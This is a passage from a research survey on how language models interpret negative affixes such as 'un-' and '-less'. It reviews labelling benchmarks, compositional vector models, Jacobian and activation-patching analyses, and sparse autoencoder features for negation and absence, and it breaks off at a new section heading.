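### Negation and negative sentiment

A negative affix doesn't always make a word unfavourable. "Fearless" is usually praise, and "incredible" can be too. Truong and colleagues asked Flan-T5, LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 to label words with negative affixes as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the answers with labels that two researchers had checked. All three models did almost perfectly on negative words and much worse on positive and neutral ones. Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2 often called neutral words negative, whereas GPT-4 tended to call positive words neutral.

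This bias might be reasonable. Horn points out that un- usually attaches to adjectives for a normal or expected state, so many words with the prefix are unfavourable, and "negative" will often be the right guess when a model is uncertain about one of them. The bias becomes a fault when the model should be able to classify the word correctly, as with "fearless".

Truong and colleagues also tested the models on sentences from two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The models did about as well on sentences with affixal negation as on sentences without it in SST-2, and better in Rotten Tomatoes. Among the sentences with affixal negation, they were more accurate when the review was negative than when it was positive.

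Replacing the affix with "not", so that "uninteresting" became "not interesting", made the models slightly less accurate. Truong and colleagues conclude that affixal negation is a stronger cue to sentiment than "not". A simpler explanation is that the two expressions differ in meaning. "Uninteresting" is a contrary of "interesting" and clearly a criticism, but a film that is not interesting may merely be average. The replacement can also produce awkward phrases such as "a not interesting film". Reviews usually contain many other clues to the writer's opinion, so this test provides little evidence of how much the affix contributes.

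### Tests on later models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on current models. Newer studies of negation mostly test the word "not" or mix affixes with other kinds of negation.

*This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025) has a negative affix in its title but does not test affixes separately. Barreto and Jana asked models to judge statements true or false and tried prompts that warn about negation, such as a reminder to look for words like "not" and "never". They also measured models' attention to negation, but counted only attention to "no", "never" and "not".

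Other work includes negative affixes but does not test them separately. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test that added a small share of words like "useless" and "impossible" to the more usual negations. Accuracy still fell on negated text, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, did particularly badly on questions and dialogue. But the added material also included "doubt", "hardly" and "fails to", so it is unclear what the affixes contributed. In *From No to Know*, Vatsa, Bharati and colleagues (2025) argue, without testing it, that interpreting negative prefixes is a key challenge for multilingual models because prefixes with similar spellings can have different meanings.

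Two studies separate affixes from other negation, and both suggest that affixes are harder. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) tested models that search for documents. Each item has two documents and two queries that differ in negation, and the model has to rank the right document first for both queries. In an existing set of 225 items, the models did better on negation with words like "not" than on affixal negation. However, only 54 items were affixal, and a language model had sorted the items by type of negation. On items that Petcu and colleagues generated, only exceptions, as with "besides", differed significantly from the other types.

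The other study, *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026), used CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, answered 56.4% of questions correctly when the negation was affixal and 60.5% when it was a single word such as "not". For a smaller version of the model, the gap was less than one percentage point. The questions and passages also differ between the groups, so the four-point gap may have little to do with the affixes.

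Tan and Blanco gave models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article contains negation. Their main result is that training on affixal negation usually helped more than training on "not" and similar words. On CondaQA, it raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, an older model, from 54.1% to 68.0%, while training on single-word negation raised it to 65.2%. For Llama 3.2-3B, the gain was under one percentage point and not statistically significant.

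The models may not have learned what negative affixes mean. In this exercise, a model receives only the first sentence and has to guess what comes next, so it never reads the affixed word that determines the right answer. The exercise may teach a model when writers tend to use negation, which could well help with questions about it, but it gives the model no direct practice at interpreting "unable" or "careless".

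*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests the most recent models, which did better with negative prefixes than with "not". If Savir must be at a party, then he is probably there, so the correct answer to "Is it incorrect that Savir is probably there?" is "No". Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models many questions of this kind, using either "incorrect" and "invalid" or "not correct" and "not valid". The models were right 52.3% of the time with the prefixes and 33.6% of the time with "not". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78.1% of the time with the prefixes and 20.8% with "not".

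These results don't show that models find prefixes easier to understand. People who ask "Is it not correct that Savir is probably there?" often expect the answer "Yes", because they are asking for agreement. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but count "Yes" as wrong. Opus answered "Yes" to 66% of the questions with "not" and only 10% of those with a prefix, as we would expect if it often took the ones with "not" as requests for agreement.

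The results for "false" are a better comparison, because "false" is negative but has no affix. Across all models, accuracy was 58.4% with "false", 56.0% with "incorrect" and 48.8% with "invalid", so the prefix gave no advantage. The comparison covers only two prefixed words, both very common, and most of the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. It does not test whether Opus could interpret "un-vibble".

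### What a correct label cannot show

A model can label "unhappy" as negative in several ways, and the label alone doesn't show which one it used. It may have memorised the whole word as negative, perhaps from one of the many web pages that list words with negative prefixes. It may combine the meanings of "un-" and "happy". Or it may rely only on the word starting with "un" and the rest being a familiar adjective.

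Tests with invented words and look-alikes rule out only the simplest explanations of how a model recognises negative affixes. A model cannot have memorised an invented word such as "un-vibble", but it can call the word negative just by recognising "un-", since "vibble" has no meaning. A rule that checks only the first letters would fail on "deserve", which starts with "de-" but is not negative, but a model that knows the whole word can still get it right.

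Truong and colleagues also estimated how much each token contributed to Flan-T5's answer. Negative affixes often pushed the answer strongly towards "negative" in the sentiment task, but there was no clear pattern in the negation task. Even a strong influence from "un" would not show whether the model was following a spelling rule or combining the meanings of the word's parts, because both would depend on that token.

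The labels also don't test whether a model can identify what is missing, which is the difficult part of understanding words like "homeless", "childless", "careless" and "wireless". All four contain negation, so a model that answers "True" each time gets every label right. It could still interpret a wireless keyboard as one with no wires inside, or a neglected patient as careless.

Wrong labels are also ambiguous, because GPT-4 could have missed the negative affix in "fearless" while knowing what the word means, just as many people use "immortal" correctly without thinking about its prefix. Zhou and colleagues found that a model can answer wrongly when negation is expressed by the separate word "not", even though some of its internal components process the negation correctly, but nobody has shown the same for affixes.

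## How models build the meaning of an affixed word from its parts

A model that was not trained on the word "printerless" could still derive its meaning by combining "printer" and "-less". Models represent words as vectors, so this combination must be an operation on vectors. Researchers proposed two simple candidates before today's language models existed, and later studies test versions of them.

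### Adding a vector or applying a matrix

The simplest candidate is addition. Padó (2016), in *Predictability of Distributional Semantics in Derivational Word Formation*, writes it as:

derived word = base + affix

The vector for "driver" would be the vector for "drive" plus a vector for "-er", and every affix would be a fixed shift.

Suppose word vectors had only two numbers, the first for how favourable a word is and the second for how much it has to do with feelings. "Happy" might be (3, 4) and "unhappy" (−3, 4). The shift from "happy" to "unhappy" is (−6, 0), so that would be the vector for "un-". If "selfish" is (−2, 1), adding the same vector gives (−8, 1) for "unselfish". "Unselfish" would then be far less favourable than "selfish", even though it is a compliment.

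A matrix avoids this problem. It is a grid of weights that turns one vector into another, and each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. For "un-", the weights could be:

new first number = (−1 × old first number) + (0 × old second number)

new second number = (0 × old first number) + (1 × old second number)

The matrix turns "happy" into (−3, 4) and "selfish" into (2, 1). It makes "happy" less favourable and "selfish" more favourable because its effect depends on the base word.

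Matrices can also represent the order in which affixes attach. Adding the vectors for "un-", "lock" and "-able" gives the same sum however they are grouped, so "unlockable" gets a single vector for both of its readings. Applying the matrix for "un-" before the one for "-able" usually gives a different result from applying it after, so the two readings could have different vectors.

Marelli and Baroni (2015), in *Affixation in Semantic Space*, built a matrix for each of 34 English affixes. Multiplying the vector for "name" by the matrix for "-less" gives a vector for "nameless". Each word vector has 350 numbers and summarises which words occur near that word in about 2.8 billion words of text. They estimated each matrix from at least 50 pairs of bases and derived words, so that the products came as close as possible to the derived words' actual vectors.

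They illustrate the advantage with a simplified account of "re-". To re-sing a song is to sing it again, but to re-open a door can mean to put it back into an open state, even if nobody has opened it before. One matrix can produce both meanings if it adds "again" to verbs that often occur with "continuously" and "back" to verbs that often occur with "completely". A matrix for "-less" might help to choose between the relations in "homeless" and "childless" if the vectors for "home" and "child" contain the necessary information. It could not distinguish a hopeless person from a hopeless situation, because its only input is "hope".

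Lazaridou, Marelli and colleagues (2013) had already compared the two approaches on vectors of this kind in *Compositional-ly Derived Representations of Morphologically Complex Words in Distributional Semantics*. Since "-less" never occurs as a separate word, they made a vector for it by pooling the contexts of words that contain it. The table shows how similar the composed vectors were to the derived words' actual vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common. Each row covers about 35 words.

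| Affix | Base alone | Weighted addition | Addition with shared matrices | One matrix per affix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -less | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| in- | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| un- | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The method in the fourth column transforms the base with one matrix and the affix vector with another, then adds the results. It uses the same two matrices for all affixes. Giving each affix its own matrix helped noticeably with "-less" but made little difference for the two prefixes. Lazaridou and colleagues did not include a comparison with the average "-less" word, so it is hard to know how much of any score reflects the meaning of a particular word. If "-less" words tend to occur in similar contexts, a method that ignored the base could also do fairly well.

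The second experiment covered all the affixes and used words whose own vectors were poor, often because the words were rare. People rated how closely each word was related to the nearest neighbours of its composed vector. On a seven-point scale, weighted addition averaged 4.12 and the affix-specific matrices 3.09. However, relatedness is a poor measure for negative words. Both additive methods gave "operable" as the nearest neighbour of "inoperable", while the matrix gave "inoperative". People would probably rate "operable" as closely related to "inoperable", even though it means the opposite.

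Korochkina (2026) applied a model of the same family to the vocabulary of 1,200 popular books and concluded that ordinary text is regular enough for the core meanings of affixes to be learned from it. A transformer could therefore learn them from its training text, but this finding does not show whether it does anything like adding a vector or applying a matrix.

### A matrix inside GPT-J

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, looked for such operations in two small, older transformers, GPT-J and Llama-7b. They took their words from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Some relations are inflections, such as from "child" to "children". Others form new words, for instance by adding "-less" to a noun or "un-" to an adjective. The rest concern facts about the world, such as the usual colour of an object,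 or relations between word meanings, such as synonymy.

The prompts for each relation gave a few solved examples followed by a new base, so that the model would supply the matching word. Let s be the vector at the base in an early or middle layer, and let o be the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token. We can treat everything the model does between s and o as one function, o = F(s).

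This function passes through many layers and is complicated. Near any particular s, however, a much simpler function comes close to it, just as a straight line comes close to a curve near the point where it touches. For vectors, the slope of that line is a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Xia and Kalita averaged the Jacobian over eight prompts to get a matrix W. They also averaged what was left over, F(s) − Ws, to get a vector b, known as the bias. For a new base, the approximation is:

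o ≈ βWs + b

The number β, set to 7, compensates for rescaling inside the model. The approximation with β and b is the "affine" version, and the "linear" version is just Ws. Since b is the same for every base, comparing the two versions shows how much a constant contributes.

Xia and Kalita tested the approximation on new pairs for which the model itself had given the right answer. They counted it as faithful if it ranked the same token first as the full model did. These are the average scores for GPT-J:

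| Relations | Linear (Ws) | Affine (βWs + b) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations | 40% | 61% |

Results for Llama-7b were similar. In German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the linear version reached 56% on plurals and the affine version reached 68%. On the colours of objects, they reached 19% and 70%, so the constant mattered much more there.

They also tried adding only a constant vector to s, without the matrix, but this failed to reproduce the morphological relations. They conclude that the model encodes morphology mainly by multiplication rather than addition.

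### What the first token leaves out

An average over 14 relations that include plurals does not show that "un-" and "-less" behave the same way. Xia and Kalita mention that most morphological relations gained less from the affine version than relations of fact or meaning did, but prefixes were among the exceptions.

The scoring method suggests why a constant guess can do well on adjectives with "un-". If the tokenizer cuts "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", the correct first token is "un", as it would be for "unkind" and "unfair". A constant that raised the logit of "un" would be faithful for all three words without representing anything about happiness, kindness or fairness. The "un-" adjectives in the test set begin with only 7 different tokens, whereas the plurals begin with 47. Xia and Kalita give this lack of variety as a reason why a linear map may suit "un-" badly, but it also makes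 a constant guess unusually effective.

Leaving out b doesn't entirely rule out this possibility. The vectors for different adjectives in the same kind of prompt probably have a lot in common, and W turns the common part into nearly the same output every time, which could promote "un". Researchers could check this by applying W to the average of the adjective vectors and seeing whether "un" still comes first.

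With "-less", the shortcut would be to copy the base word. If "hopeless" is split into the tokens "hope" and "less", the correct first token is "hope". GPT-J would produce "less" at the next step, which the approximation doesn't cover.

An appendix gives some evidence on copying. For three relations, Xia and Kalita counted how often the top token from the linear version was the full word, only its stem, or something wrong:

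| Relation | Full word | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb + -tion | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective + -ness | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The plural results are convincing and include "children" and "women", which a model could not get by copying the singular. The suffix "-ness" is the best guide to "-less", since both usually follow a base whose spelling changes little or not at all. For "-ness", the top token was the full word in only 7 of 48 cases. "Happy" did yield "happiness", so the matrix sometimes does more than copy. But the appendix has no counts for "-less" or "un-", and copying could explain much of a high score for "-less".

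Xia and Kalita left out two relations because of problems preparing the data. One was gradable antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", which would have made a useful comparison because the answer often shares no letters with the question.

Even a perfect score would be evidence only about how a model produces "hopeless" from "hope" on request. A model might do this without representing what the word means, much as a person can add "-less" to an unfamiliar noun. Xia and Kalita also did not test whether changing s in the way W predicts would change the model's answer. They expect it would, because earlier work on the affine version found that faithfulness and causal effects are correlated.

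### Adding up the pieces of a word

*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that combining the pieces of a word resembled simple addition in most of the six models studied.

They collected 3,432 English words that are single tokens in all six models but can also be split into two shorter tokens. They ran each whole word and each piece through a model separately and added the vectors of the two pieces. They then used 2,745 of the words to fit a rotation or reflection that brought these sums as close as possible to the whole-word vectors. On the remaining 687, they checked how often the transformed sum was closer to the right word than to any other.

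Addition did better than multiplying the two vectors number by number or taking the absolute difference between them. How well it did depended on the model:

- In Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, the sums matched the whole words well through all the layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was good in early layers and weakened later.
- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, there was a moderate match for the starting vectors, which disappeared almost immediately.

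When Peng and colleagues ran the two pieces through the model together, so that the model could use the first when processing the second, the match improved in every model. It was then good in the middle layers of the Llama models. Versions of the models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, showed much the same patterns, so the differences must arise earlier in training.

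These results are weaker evidence about meaning than the word "composition" suggests. About two-thirds of the words are roots with no affix. Peng and colleagues split "numeric" into "n" and "umeric", "num" and "eric", and "numer" and "ic". They split "limit" into "li" and "mit", neither of which contributes a meaning to the whole. If the sum of the vectors for "li" and "mit" resembles the vector for "limit", the most likely reason is that all three contain information about spelling.

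Words with real internal structure, such as "prepared", matched better than roots. This could be a sign that meanings combine. But if one piece is a word closely related to the whole, its vector may already be close to the whole word's vector, whatever the other piece adds. Comparing how well the sum matches with how well the longer piece matches alone would show how much the addition contributes.

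Peng and colleagues also trained probes on the sums. The probes distinguished roots from other words with a score above 80%, compared with about 56% for guessing. The sums therefore preserve some information about word structure, but each word was a single token, so the models did not need to assemble it from its parts.

Nor do the results really conflict with those of Xia and Kalita. Call the fitted rotation R. Because R is a matrix, it acts on a sum by acting on each part:

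R(base + affix) = R × base + R × affix

For any one affix, the last term is constant, so the result is a matrix applied to the base plus a constant vector. Xia and Kalita's affine approximation has the same form, but they estimated a new matrix for each relation, while Peng and colleagues fitted one matrix per layer for all words.

Xia and Kalita's matrix must account for the affix and also convert a vector from a middle layer into the format of the final layer. They tested addition without a matrix to make this conversion, so addition could have failed for that reason even if the affix itself is only a shift.

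A fair test would compare two methods: one conversion matrix for all affixes plus a separate vector for each, and a separate matrix for each affix. Lazaridou and colleagues made a similar comparison with the older word vectors and found that separate matrices were clearly better for only one of the three negative affixes, "-less". Neither of the transformer studies made this comparison, which would need test words like "unselfish" and "painless", because a shift that makes "happy" less favourable can't also make "selfish" more favourable.

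Some evidence suggests that a shift is enough for inflection. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes on 25 models and could read features such as tense and number from nearly every layer, even where the identity of the word had become harder to recover. It also took the difference between the average vectors for "-ed" and "-ing" forms and added it to the vector for a word like "jumped". In most models, a linear probe tended to classify the result as an "-ing" form. However, the shift was tested only with a probe, and moving a vector from the middle of one group towards the middle of another is almost bound to affect a probe trained to separate them, whether or not the model's next word would change. An inflection also contributes much the same thing to nearly every verb, so a shift that works for "-ing" might fail for "un-".

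### Following an affix through a drug name

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best causal evidence on affixes, although the affixes it studies are not negative. Drug names follow an international system in which parts of the name indicate the type of drug. For example, the "-cillin" in "ampicillin" marks a group of antibiotics.

Mo and colleagues made drug names by joining invented stems to real affixes, as in "dimicillin", or to invented ones, as in "dimiglimto". For each name, ten models chose between the definition that fits the affix, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". They chose the fitting definition more often when the affix was real. Some also treated "tablecillin" as a medicine.

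For 653 real drugs, Mo and colleagues then estimated how much of a model's answer depended on the affix. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right definition. The affix score is:

(p with invented stem and real affix − p with both invented) / (p for the real name − p with both invented)

If these probabilities were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the score would be 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the affix alone would account for three-quarters of the real name's effect. A similar score measures the stem's contribution, and a third measures the effect that appears only when the right stem and affix occur together. In OLMo-3-7B, the main source of the effect was the affix for 120 drugs and the whole name for 115. In Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers were 206 and 157. For most of the other drugs, the models did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one.

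The more often a drug's name occurred in OLMo's training text, the more the model's answer tended to depend on the whole name and the less on the affix, though both correlations were weak. We would expect this if models store common words whole and rely on the parts of rare ones. *DagoBERT* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2020) found a related pattern in BERT, which was much better at restoring a missing prefix when its extra training could include the same bases.

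A model that relies on a word's parts can get its meaning wrong. When Mo and colleagues asked OLMo about antazoline, it described the effects of naphazoline, another drug with the same ending. The error is like taking "inflammable" to mean "not flammable".

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to follow the affix through the model. They ran the model on a name with an invented stem and a real affix, then copied one vector at a time from that run into a run on a wholly invented name. They chose 168 matched sets of names in which the prompts had the same number of tokens and the model clearly distinguished the real name from the invented one.

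In both OLMo and Qwen, copying the vector at the last token of the name had a strong effect in roughly layers 2 to 10. In later layers, the strongest effects were at the final token of the prompt. Restoring the real stem had much less effect than restoring the affix. In Meditron3, a medical version of Qwen, the effect at the end of the name peaked in layer 4, where copying the vector raised the probability of the right definition by about 18 percentage points. The effect at the end of the prompt peaked in layer 25, at about 27 points.

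The early effect occurs at the end of the name, as expected for endings like "-cillin", so its position is less informative than its layers. In Meditron3, the effect peaked in layer 0 for tokens in the middle of the name, in layer 3 for the second-to-last token and in layer 4 for the last one. The effect at the middle tokens was small, but the order fits a process in which attention gathers the pieces of an affix at the end of the name. Such a process would help explain why Mo and colleagues, like Truong and colleagues in their labelling test, found no significant link between tokenization and the models' use of affixes.

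Mo and colleagues also found a single direction in OLMo's vectors that influenced whether it relied on the affix. Pushing the vectors along this direction in layer 8 changed 84% of clear choices of the fitting definition to "non-existent drug". Pushing them the other way changed 76% of clear "non-existent" answers to the fitting definition. A random direction had almost no effect. Because the same direction worked for many affixes, it can't represent the meaning of "-cillin" or any other single affix. It is closer to a control on how much the model relies on the name, so it doesn't support the idea that an affix is a vector added to its base.

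The models seldom mentioned the affix when asked to explain their choices. Qwen chose the fitting definition for 41 of 70 names with invented stems and real affixes, but mentioned the affix in only 8 of those 41 answers.

Some of this probably applies to negative suffixes. If a model receives "hopeless" as several tokens, information about "-less" could also collect at the last token in early layers and reach the end of the prompt later. For "unhappy", attention would have to carry information forwards from the prefix to the base. But a model can identify a drug's class from "-cillin" without using "dimi". To represent "hopeless", it has to apply the idea of lacking to the meaning of "hope", a step the drug experiments do not test.

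Repeating the experiment with "-less" would also require interpreting the scores differently. Mo and colleagues attribute an effect to knowledge of the particular drug when it depends on having both the right stem and the right affix. But "hopeless" would show the same pattern whether the model had memorised the word or combined its parts, because the meaning "without hope" depends on both parts. The test words would therefore have to be ones a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as Marelli and Baroni's "herringless".

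## Internal features that respond to absence and negation

If a model represents absence internally, a sparse autoencoder might find that representation as a feature. The public website Neuronpedia catalogues sparse autoencoder features for many models. Each feature's page lists one or more short labels, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the tokens whose logits it raises most. Several labels mention absence, but a feature with such a label might only respond to the letters "-less".

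### A "-less" feature in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers. Feature 1410 comes from a dictionary of 24,576 features for the vectors that enter the model's layer 1. Layer numbers start at 0, so only one layer has processed the text by this point.

GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the feature "adjectives ending in '-less'", and GPT-4o mini labeled it "instances of the concept of lack or absence". Both labels fit "hopeless", but only GPT-4o mini's implies that the feature will also be active on "without hope".

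The ten tokens the feature promotes most are "eless", "ness", "nesses", "soever", "ly", "bage", "NESS", "iness", "icity" and "liness". Most are word endings. Adding "ness" or "ly" to "hopeless" gives "hopelessness" or "hopelessly", so the feature seems to help the model continue a word it has begun. None of the ten is a word meaning "lacking" or "without", though "soever" is the end of "whatsoever", which people often use to strengthen a denial ("no hope whatsoever").

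*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) turns this kind of inspection into a number:

suffix diversity = number of different three-letter endings among the top tokens / number of top tokens

A low value suggests that the tokens share a grammatical form. Feature 1410's ten tokens have seven different endings, so its value is 0.7. This understates the tokens' similarity, because the formula treats "ness", "NESS" and "nesses" as having three different endings.

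The promoted tokens support GPT-3.5 Turbo's label but don't prove it. They show only the feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through the remaining eleven layers, which could use it to work out that something is missing. Even a model that understood "hopeless" perfectly would also need to predict "ness" after it.

The feature's low activation rate is better evidence against GPT-4o mini's label. The feature is active on 0.008% of tokens, or about one in 12,500. In ordinary English, "without" alone is several times more common than that, and "no" is more common still, so a feature for absence in general should be active much more often.

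A direct test would use words and phrases on which the possible readings disagree:

| Text | If it tracks the letters "less" | If it tracks the suffix -less | If it tracks absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopeless | active | active | active |
| without hope | inactive | inactive | active |
| unless | active | inactive | inactive |
| priceless | active | active | inactive |

"Unless" means roughly "if not", so it involves negation but doesn't describe anything as lacking. "Priceless" is the least reliable of the four, because a model might first represent the literal meaning, "without a price", and represent the usual meaning only in later layers. The test should also include words that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between "hopeless" and "unless" might only reflect whether "less" is a separate token.

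### Why an automatic label is a hypothesis

According to *DECODE* (2026), dictionaries typically contain between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model texts that activate a feature and ask it what the texts have in common. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) credits Bills and colleagues with first proposing this approach, for single neurons.

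Examples such as "homeless", "useless" and "hopeless" fit both labels of feature 1410, so more of them would not show which label is right. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and proposes testing them on sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, calls a feature's description "a hypothesis about its behavior". The review rates support for a label as weak if the label rests only on selected examples where the feature is active, moderate if it correctly predicts where the feature will be active in new text, and stronger if it also survives difficult counterexamples and separates the feature from similar ones. Neuronpedia gives no such test results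 for either label of feature 1410.

Labels also depend on which model writes them. For a feature in layer 22 of Google's Gemma-2-27B, Neuronpedia shows both "negation" and a label about logical negation markers in code, such as "!". Only the broader label predicts activity on "She is not happy". For another feature, in layer 10, one model's label is "negation and punctuation", while another's describes common function words such as "a", "it" and "is". The token this feature promotes most is "not", which fits the first label better, but a feature can be active on "is" and promote "not" as the next word. Both labels could then be partly right, the first about what the feature promotes and the second about what activates it.

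Even a label that accurately predicts when a feature is active may reveal little about what the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which features from randomised models sometimes received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Every token has its own starting vector, even in an untrained model, so an autoencoder could find a feature for the token "less" in a model that had learned nothing about the suffix "-less".

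A feature's inactivity is equally hard to interpret. A dictionary may divide one concept among several features, so that one covers "-less" and another covers "without". It may also contain a general feature for absence that is inactive on "hopeless" because a more specific feature already carries the information. If feature 1410 were inactive on "without hope", it could still represent absence in words with "-less", but it would not be a general feature for absence.

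The division between features is sometimes arbitrary. *DECODE* gives the example of two features that each look sensible alone but cover different mathematical terms for no discernible reason. In layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia labels one feature "negation words and phrases" and another "negation words used in various contexts". These features might respond to different kinds of negation or divide the same words at random, and the labels don't show which.

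### Similar features in other layers and models

Three more features on Neuronpedia have labels that mention absence, one of them also in GPT-2 Small. The table compares them with feature 1410.

| Model and layer | Labels, shortened | Most promoted tokens | Suffix diversity | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | adjectives in "-less"; lack or absence | eless, ness, nesses | 0.7 | 0.008% |
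| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | absence or removal; the word "less" | edly, autom, hearted | 1.0 | 0.026% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, layer 12 | absence, particularly "less" | tenerife, postolic, medusa | 0.9 | 0.113% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | negation; absence or lack | .scalablytyped, Extern, nite | 1.0 | 0.188% |

Neuronpedia's labels for the layer 5 feature differ in much the same way as those for feature 1410. One label describes phrases about absence or removal, "often with negative connotations", and the other describes only the word "less". On its own, "less" usually means a smaller amount, so a person with less hope than yesterday still has some. If the feature is active on "less hope" as well as "hopeless", it probably responds to the letters "less" rather than to absence. The tokens it promotes include "theless", the end of "nonetheless", but most of the others have no obvious connection with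 "less" or with absence.

The Gemma feature on Neuronpedia is slightly more informative. Three of its ten most promoted tokens, "seless", "ELESS" and "thoughtless", end in "less", but none of the ten is a word such as "without" or "lacking". The other seven include "tenerife" and "medusa". The Llama feature on Neuronpedia has the broadest label, but none of its promoted tokens support that label. The feature is also active on fewer than one token in 500, which is probably too few to include every "not".

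The unrelated tokens leave these labels with little support besides the examples that produced them. The labels could still be right, because a feature in a middle layer may affect the output mainly through later layers. The four features also come from different models and dictionaries, so they don't show how one representation of absence develops from layer to layer.

### Features that add or remove "not"

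The evidence is much better for features that respond to the separate word "not". In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) looked for them in three models using pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They also used similar pairs in French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

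They measured each feature at the start of the verb or other word being negated, and ranked the features by:

average activity in negative sentences − average activity in positive sentences

They then asked the model to translate a sentence while they added a feature's direction to the original sentence's vectors or subtracted it from them. An intervention succeeded if the translation gained or lost a negation but otherwise kept its meaning. The test sentences had different verbs from the sentences used to find the features.

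Nguyen and colleagues used one feature in Gemma-3-4B to add and remove negation, and each succeeded at least 91% of the time in all four languages. A feature in Qwen3.5-9B worked at least 93% of the time, and the best one in Llama-3.1-8B worked between 57% and 92% of the time. This Llama feature is different from the one in the table above, though both come from the same layer and dictionary. When they pushed the vectors in random directions instead, they never added a negation in the typical run and removed one at most 8% of the time.

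The three features are active on different tokens. In 150 negative English sentences, the Gemma feature was active on "not" or "cannot" every time, though it was also active on "the" 23 times. Llama's feature was mostly active on tokens after the negative word, including the full stop, and Qwen's on both the negative word and later tokens. The Gemma feature also responded to *không* in Vietnamese and *pas* in French, which share no spelling with "not". There is no similar evidence for the "-less" features, which could be tested on the German *hoffnungslos* ("hopeless") and the French *sans espoir* ("without hope").

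The Gemma feature does not detect negation perfectly, since it was sometimes active on a Chinese word that appears in positive sentences where "not" would appear in negative ones. Nguyen and colleagues also used unusually strong interventions, making each push about four times as large as the average difference between negative and positive sentences. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an edit can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. The high success rates therefore show that these features can control negation, but not that the models ordinarily rely on them.

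In 44 cases, the models had translated a Chinese negation into English with a negative prefix or an opposite, as in "unclear", "unwilling" and "dissatisfied". Subtracting a direction for negation reversed the meaning in 30 of them (68%). This direction was the average difference between negative and positive sentences, not a single sparse autoencoder feature.

This result suggests that one internal signal can lead a model to write either "not clear" or "unclear", but it doesn't show that reading "unclear" produces the same signal. Nguyen and colleagues changed the vectors of the Chinese text, which expressed negation with a separate marker, and the prefix appeared only in the translation. They leave negative affixes to future work.

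### Invented words in Gemma-2-27B

In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about affixes. They presented the work at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, but only the abstract appears to be publicly available.

The first experiments used GPT-2 Small, which performed close to chance on artificial logic tasks and seemed to rely on which words were present rather than on how they fitted together. Later experiments used Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model, with invented words so that it couldn't rely on facts about the world. A model may have learned that stones are not alive, for example, but not whether "blickets" are.

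Tariq and colleagues report a small set of features in layer 10 that are active for "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". They could invert what they call the model's logical state by intervening on these features. When they ablated features in early layers, representations in later layers "collapsed" by about 40%.

If the results hold up, they are the most direct evidence so far of a link between "un-" and separate negative words inside a model. "Fail" and "un-" share no spelling, so a feature that is active for both can't just be detecting a string of letters. But it could still be matching a learned list of negative expressions. To rule that out, the features would also have to be inactive on "uncle" and "under", and their effect would have to depend on what the negation applies to.

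The abstract does not specify how many words with "un-" the tests included, how often the intervention succeeded, or whether changing random features had a similar effect. It also does not specify what fell by 40%, which could be the activity of later features or the model's accuracy. The early features would matter much more if it was accuracy, because the model could still have given the right answer with 60% of the later features' activity remaining.

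Tariq and colleagues call the layer 10 features "generalized semantic operators". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, negation in logic switches a statement between true and false, and it can apply to its own output. The two negations in "It is not the case that the blicket is not red" should cancel out. A feature that merely activates whenever a negative word appears would activate twice in that sentence, which would not show that the model had cancelled the negations. They report no test of double negation in the abstract.

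It also doesn't mention "-less". Results for "un-" may not carry over to that suffix, because "unhappy" places someone on a scale, whereas "hopeless" describes a lack of hope. Even "un-" and "not" may not be the same operation, since Hasan and colleagues found that models often answered differently when a prefix replaced "not".

### Finding an opposite

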